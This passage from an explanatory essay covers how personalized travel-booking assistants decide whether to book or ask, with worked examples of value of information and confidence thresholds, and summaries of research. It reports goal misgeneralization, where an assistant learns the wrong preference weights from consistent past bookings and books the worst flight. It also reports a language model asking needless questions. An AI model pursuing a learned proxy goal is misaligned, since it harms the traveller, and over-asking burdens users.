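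The assistant's choices can reveal some of what the record contains, even if outsiders can't see the record itself. A hotel that receives a request for a ground-floor room near the entrance can guess that the guest has trouble walking. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders could recover much of what an assistant had saved about its user without seeing the record. On a scale from 0 to 1, their recovery score was 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier method. On three commercial memory services it was 0.500, compared with 0.180. The defence that reduced recovery most also made the assistants less useful, because the choices that reveal a preference are often the ones that serve the user well.

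A designer can still limit what there is to find. The assistant needs to know that the traveller wants an aisle seat, but rarely needs to save that the reason is a bad knee. This conflicts with the advice to record reasons, which help to decide where a preference applies. The reason for liking JetBlue is usually harmless and worth keeping. When the reason touches on health, religion or money troubles, it is better to save only the seat, meal or price limit, and accept that the assistant will have to ask again when the traveller needs a hotel.

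## Choosing between booking and asking

In November the assistant has a posterior for the traveller's preferences and a new list of flights. It can book one now, or ask a question and book afterwards. Lin and colleagues left learning to ask for future work, but decision theory has a standard rule for the choice:

1. Score every flight under each possible set of preference weights, and average the scores using the posterior probabilities. The average is the flight's *expected reward*.
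2. Find the flight with the highest expected reward.
3. Estimate how much the answer to a question would raise the expected reward of the booking. This is the question's *value of information*.
4. Ask if that value is higher than the cost of the question in time and annoyance. Otherwise, book the flight from step 2.

A question is useful only if some answer would change the booking. If the traveller would want the same flight under every plausible set of weights, the assistant has no reason to ask, however unsure it is about the weights.

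The calculation is simplest for an imaginary question that reveals the weights completely. Its value is

E_θ[max_ξ r_θ(ξ)] − max_ξ E_θ[r_θ(ξ)]

where E_θ means the average over the posterior and max_ξ means the score of the best flight. In the first term, the assistant learns the weights before it picks a flight. In the second, it has to pick the flight that is best on average. The difference is called the *value of perfect information*. No real question about the weights can be worth more, so if asking costs more than this, the assistant can book without working out what it would have asked.

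### Two bookings after one remark

After the single remark "JetBlue", the combined model gave the four invented travellers the probabilities in the table below. Fares again run from 0 to 1. There are two new lists, one with JetBlue at 1 and Delta at 0, and one with American at 1, Delta at 0 and no JetBlue flight. For each list, the last two columns show how much higher each traveller scores the expensive flight than the cheap Delta one.

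| Traveller | Probability | JetBlue over Delta | American over Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue fan | 0.419 | 1 | 0 |
| Big spender | 0.194 | 1 | 1 |
| Bargain hunter | 0.032 | −1 | −1 |
| Thrifty fan | 0.355 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Expected advantage** | | 0.758 | −0.016 |
| **Value of perfect information** | | 0.032 | 0.194 |

On the first list, only the bargain hunter would want the Delta flight. Perfect information would save that traveller 1 point, but the probability that the traveller is a bargain hunter is 0.032, so the average gain is only 0.032 points. The assistant should book JetBlue unless asking takes almost no time or effort.

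On the second list, Delta leads by only 0.016, but there is a 0.194 chance that the traveller is a big spender, who would gain a full point from the American flight. The assistant should therefore ask if the drawback of asking is less than 0.194 points, and otherwise book Delta. The near tie alone wouldn't justify a question, since it could mean that nobody cares which flight they get.

The action-only model would have put American ahead by 0.167 and booked the expensive flight, even though the traveller had only mentioned an airline. Under that model, the value of perfect information would also be 0.167, so the model's mistake does the most damage in an assistant that never asks.

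To compare these values with the inconvenience of a question, the assistant needs both in the same units. For the thrifty fan, half a point is worth $150, the difference between October's lowest and highest fares. At that rate, 0.194 is worth about $58 and 0.032 about $10. Most people would probably answer a short question for $58.

The averages also depend on how strongly the designer assumes each kind of traveller feels. Doubling all the big spender's weights doesn't change which flights they prefer, but it changes the average, and American would then beat Delta by 0.177. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem in their game by drawing everybody's weights from the same five values. A company could instead convert everything into dollars, but this fails for the JetBlue fan, who doesn't mind what a flight costs.

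These figures cover a single booking. If the traveller faces the same choice ten times a year, an answer worth 0.032 for one booking could be worth up to 0.32 over the year. It will be worth less if the traveller's later remarks would have given the assistant the same information.

### How confident the assistant should be

FLIGHTPREF gives the assistant 25 points for a correct choice, −100 for a wrong one and −20 for asking. A guess that has probability p of being right earns 25p − 100(1 − p), or 125p − 100, points on average. This equals −20 when p is 0.64, so the assistant should ask when it is less than 64% sure.

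That calculation assumes that the assistant earns no other points in a round when it asks. Lin and colleagues' description of the scoring is unclear about whether a correct choice after asking also earns the 25 points. If it does, and the answer makes the right flight clear, asking earns a net 5 points and the break-even confidence rises to 84%.

The assistant should compare the threshold with its confidence about the current list, even though the combined model's average accuracy of 59.1% is below both thresholds. For example, it might be 85% sure on half the lists and 33.2% sure on the other half, which averages 59.1%. If asking loses 20 points, always guessing loses an average of 26 points a round, while guessing only when it is 85% sure and asking otherwise loses about 7. This works only if the confidence is accurate. An assistant that is right 60% of the time when it claims to be 85%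 sure loses an average of 25 points on each of those guesses.

For other costs, the break-even confidence is

(loss from a wrong booking − cost of asking) / (gain from a right booking + loss from a wrong booking)

If the traveller can cancel free of charge and a wrong booking loses only 30 points, the threshold for booking without asking falls to 18%. Even a random guess among three flights is right a third of the time, so the assistant should never ask. If the ticket is non-refundable and a wrong booking loses 500 points, the threshold is 91%. With the same posterior, the assistant can therefore be justified in booking one ticket straight away and asking about another.

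A confidence threshold can make the assistant ask needless questions. If two flights are almost identical, the assistant may be only 50% sure which one the traveller prefers, but a mistake would hardly matter. The value of information avoids this problem because it also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

The threshold also does not account for later rounds. Each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 1.25 points per guess. If a remark makes the assistant four percentage points more accurate on five later guesses, it adds 25 points, more than the 20 points lost by asking.

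### When past bookings fit two preferences

An assistant can learn from good examples and still book the worst flight available. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use flight booking to illustrate this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system gets correct feedback in training but learns to pursue a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour there.

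In their example, Alice shows an assistant two of her past bookings. The assistant describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night.

| Alice booked | She passed over |
|---|---|
| Nonstop night flight, cost 7 | One-stop night flight, cost 4; one-stop day flight, cost 8 |
| Nonstop night flight, cost 8 | One-stop night flight, cost 5; one-stop day flight, cost 7 |

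Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to find 1, −5 and 2, which would mean she enjoys high fares and night flights. These weights fit both bookings because Alice took the only nonstop flight each time, which a strong dislike of stops is enough to explain. With the stop weight at −5, any cost weight above about −1.67 fits the bookings, as long as the night weight isn't too low.

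The error becomes visible when stops no longer decide the matter. In Shah and colleagues' test, the assistant books the worst flight by Alice's standards. The same thing happens on this invented list of nonstop flights:

| Nonstop flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Night, cost 6 | −9 | 8 |
| Night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

An assistant that gave each set of weights a 50% probability would narrowly favour the day flight, which has an expected reward of 0, over the other two, which have −0.5 each. It could also calculate that learning which set is right would raise its expected reward by 3.5, because the two possible Alices want opposite flights. On either of the old lists, learning this would add nothing, because both Alices want the nonstop flight.

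Keeping a posterior isn't enough if the assistant then simply books the flight with the highest expected reward. Under the logit rule with β = 1, Alice's two bookings shift the probabilities to 64% for the wrong weights and 36% for the right ones, because the wrong weights put the flights she booked further ahead of the others and so make her choices more likely. The most expensive night flight now has the highest expected reward, at 2.71 against 1.12 for the day flight. But perfect information is worth 2.88, so an assistant that also did step 3 would still ask.

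Shah and colleagues suggest a similar general remedy, which is to keep all the functions that fit the training data and defer to a person where they disagree. They warn that requiring unanimity may make a system too cautious. In the worked example, it would force the assistant to ask about the JetBlue flight because of a 3% chance that the traveller is a bargain hunter. They also warn that averaging can depend heavily on the prior.

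Suppose the assistant in Alice's case starts out 99% sure of the wrong weights and uses β = ∞. Both sets of weights explain her bookings perfectly, so it stays 99% sure. Perfect information then appears to be worth only 0.08, so the assistant books her worst flight without asking. A prior based on real travellers would help.

A missing feature is harder to detect. Perhaps Alice chose those two flights because they were the only ones from the airport near her home. The assistant has no feature for airports, so it concludes that she avoids stops. When the next nonstop flight leaves from an airport two hours away, all the assistant's candidate weights may favour that flight. The calculated value of information is then zero, so the assistant books the wrong flight without asking.

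Shah and colleagues describe a similar problem with an imaginary scheduling assistant. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Alice always met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants. Its records could not show what she would want during a pandemic. Shah and colleagues would like the assistant to ask whether she wants to meet in person or online. Calculating the value of information won't lead it to ask that question unless it can represent the change. A travel assistant would benefit from a separate check for unfamiliar situations, such as a new payer, a new companion or an airport the traveller has never used.

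Assistants can also learn to ask too many questions. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example conversations about simple sums, each with two unknown numbers that the model had to ask for. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with always asking a question before answering, as well as with asking only for missing information. Anyone training a booking assistant to ask questions should therefore include conversations in which it books immediately.

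### Learning what to ask

Once the assistant has decided to ask, a common method is to pick the question with the highest *expected information gain*, meaning the one whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the traveller the most. Researchers often measure this gain in bits. A yes-or-no question yields at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when both answers are equally likely.

The most informative question isn't always the most useful. Here are three questions the assistant could ask before choosing between the cheap Delta flight and the expensive American one:

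| Question | Who says yes | Information gain | Value for this booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does the fare matter to you?" | Everyone except the JetBlue fan | 0.98 bits | 0 |
| "Do you particularly like JetBlue?" | JetBlue fan, thrifty fan | 0.77 bits | 0.161 |
| "Would you rather have the more expensive flight?" | Big spender | 0.71 bits | 0.194 |

The first question has the highest information gain, but it doesn't help with this booking, because Delta is the best choice after either answer. The third has the lowest information gain but helps as much as perfect information would. The JetBlue question is useful here only because there are just four kinds of traveller, and most of those who don't care about JetBlue like high fares. Information gain is a better way to choose questions when the assistant expects many different bookings and doesn't yet know which weights will matter.

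Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, taught a small language model to choose questions by information gain. (This is a different team from the one that reconstructed users' saved preferences.) In one of their tasks, a simulated user has hidden weights on eight film attributes. The assistant asks ten questions, each about which of two films the user preferred, and then recommends one of 40 films the user hasn't seen.

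A Bayesian program first played the assistant in practice conversations, always asking the question with the highest expected information gain. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate it. In some versions, the model also had to write the program's current estimate of the user's weights before each question, and a score for every film before its recommendation. The table shows how often each assistant recommended the user's favourite of the 40 films.

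| Assistant | Found the favourite |
|---|---|
| Llama without fine-tuning | 3.2% |
| Llama trained on questions and recommendations only | 8.5% |
| Llama trained on random questions, with written estimates | 17.6% |
| Llama trained on informative questions, with written estimates | 34.5% |
| The Bayesian program | 41.0% |

Good questions roughly doubled the success rate compared with random ones, and writing down the estimates roughly quadrupled it. The model without written estimates asked reasonably good questions, but it couldn't turn the answers into a recommendation. When Li and colleagues applied an explicit Bayesian calculation to the same answers to make the recommendation, they recovered much of the program's success. This is another reason to leave the final choice of flight to a program.

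Li and colleagues also trained models to decode hidden logic circuits and guess secret words, but training on any two of the three tasks gave little or no benefit on the third. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, training on flights did help with shopping, but those models only had to recommend products, not choose which questions to ask. A company would probably need to train its assistant on conversations about flights. It would also need to test the assistant with real people, because the simulated users always answered consistently.

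Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested ordinary language models on users who never volunteer information. Each simulated user has a request, such as restaurants to try in Mumbai, and one to three hidden preferences. The assistant asks one question at a time, up to ten. After each answer it makes a recommendation, and a second model, GPT-4o, judges whether that satisfies every preference. These are the success rates for two of the five topics:

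| Model | Restaurants, one preference | Restaurants, three preferences | Shopping, one preference | Shopping, three preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87% | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 40% | 63% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 30% | 73% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 20% | 53% | 17% |

On medical questions, the same models succeeded at least 87% of the time even with three preferences, so the topic matters a lot. The models are old and small by 2026 standards, and each topic had only ten users. The judge was also unreliable. Tsaknakis and colleagues had other models check its work and found that it had followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

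The conversations are more instructive than the scores. The user going to Mumbai avoids spicy food. GPT-4o mini learned this from its third question, about dietary restrictions, after asking about cuisine and type of restaurant. Qwen learned it from its fifth, after asking about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from one state and festivals. A flight assistant could make Qwen's mistake by asking which JetBlue departure suits the traveller before finding out whether their employer will pay for JetBlue.

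The judge ends the conversation as soon as a recommendation fits, so this benchmark doesn't test when to stop asking. A real assistant isn't told when it has learned enough, so it has to decide whether the next question is worth asking.

Some questions take more effort to answer than others. Few travellers could say how many dollars they would pay to avoid a stop, but most could choose between a nonstop flight at $200 and a one-stop flight at $150. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) takes this into account in a system that learns which driving routes people prefer. The system ranks possible comparisons by how uncertain its prediction of the answer is. A language model then goes down the list and picks the first comparison it predicts the person can answer, based on which earlier questions they found difficult.

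Mahmud and colleagues prove that, with enough candidate questions, this method selects more answerable questions than always taking the top-ranked one, as long as the language model judges difficulty better than chance. For example, if half of all questions are answerable and the model correctly classifies 80% of the answerable ones and 80% of the unanswerable ones, the share of selected questions that are answerable rises from 50% to 80%. The proof assumes that difficulty is unrelated to the ranking. That may not hold for flights, since a comparison that leaves the assistant unsure may also be hard for the traveller to decide.

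### Asking for confirmation before paying

An assistant can also propose a flight and ask for approval before it pays. On the list without JetBlue, it might say, "Delta is $150 and American is $300. Shall I book Delta?" If the big spender would object and the others would agree, this question is worth 0.194, as much as perfect information. On the JetBlue list, asking for approval is worth only 0.032.

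The real value of asking is probably higher than the calculated value of information, because the traveller can object for reasons the assistant cannot represent. Alice would notice that the airport is far away, even though the assistant has no feature for distance. This is a good argument for confirming expensive, non-refundable bookings even when the calculated value is close to zero.

The benefit depends on the traveller reading the proposal. If they approve nine out of ten without looking, the benefit falls from 0.194 to about 0.02. Asking for approval of every small purchase may encourage that habit, so it is better to ask only when a mistake would be costly or hard to undo. The proposal should also mention the main alternative, because a traveller who sees only the Delta flight can't say they would have preferred American.

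Showing people a provisional choice may also draw out preferences that direct questions miss. In a separate test, Tsaknakis and colleagues had two language models write article summaries for simulated users with three hidden preferences. When the users could only answer questions, the models satisfied all three preferences 64% to 80% of the time. When the users also saw a draft each turn and could comment on it, the rate rose to between 80% and 100%. Real travellers will comment less diligently than simulated users, but they can easily say that a flight they see on the screen is too early.

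If the traveller rejects the proposal, the assistant should ask what was wrong with the flight before it changes the weights. In the worked example, only the big spender would turn down the Delta flight, so one refusal would raise the probability of a big spender from 19% to 100%. But a real traveller might have refused because of the departure time.
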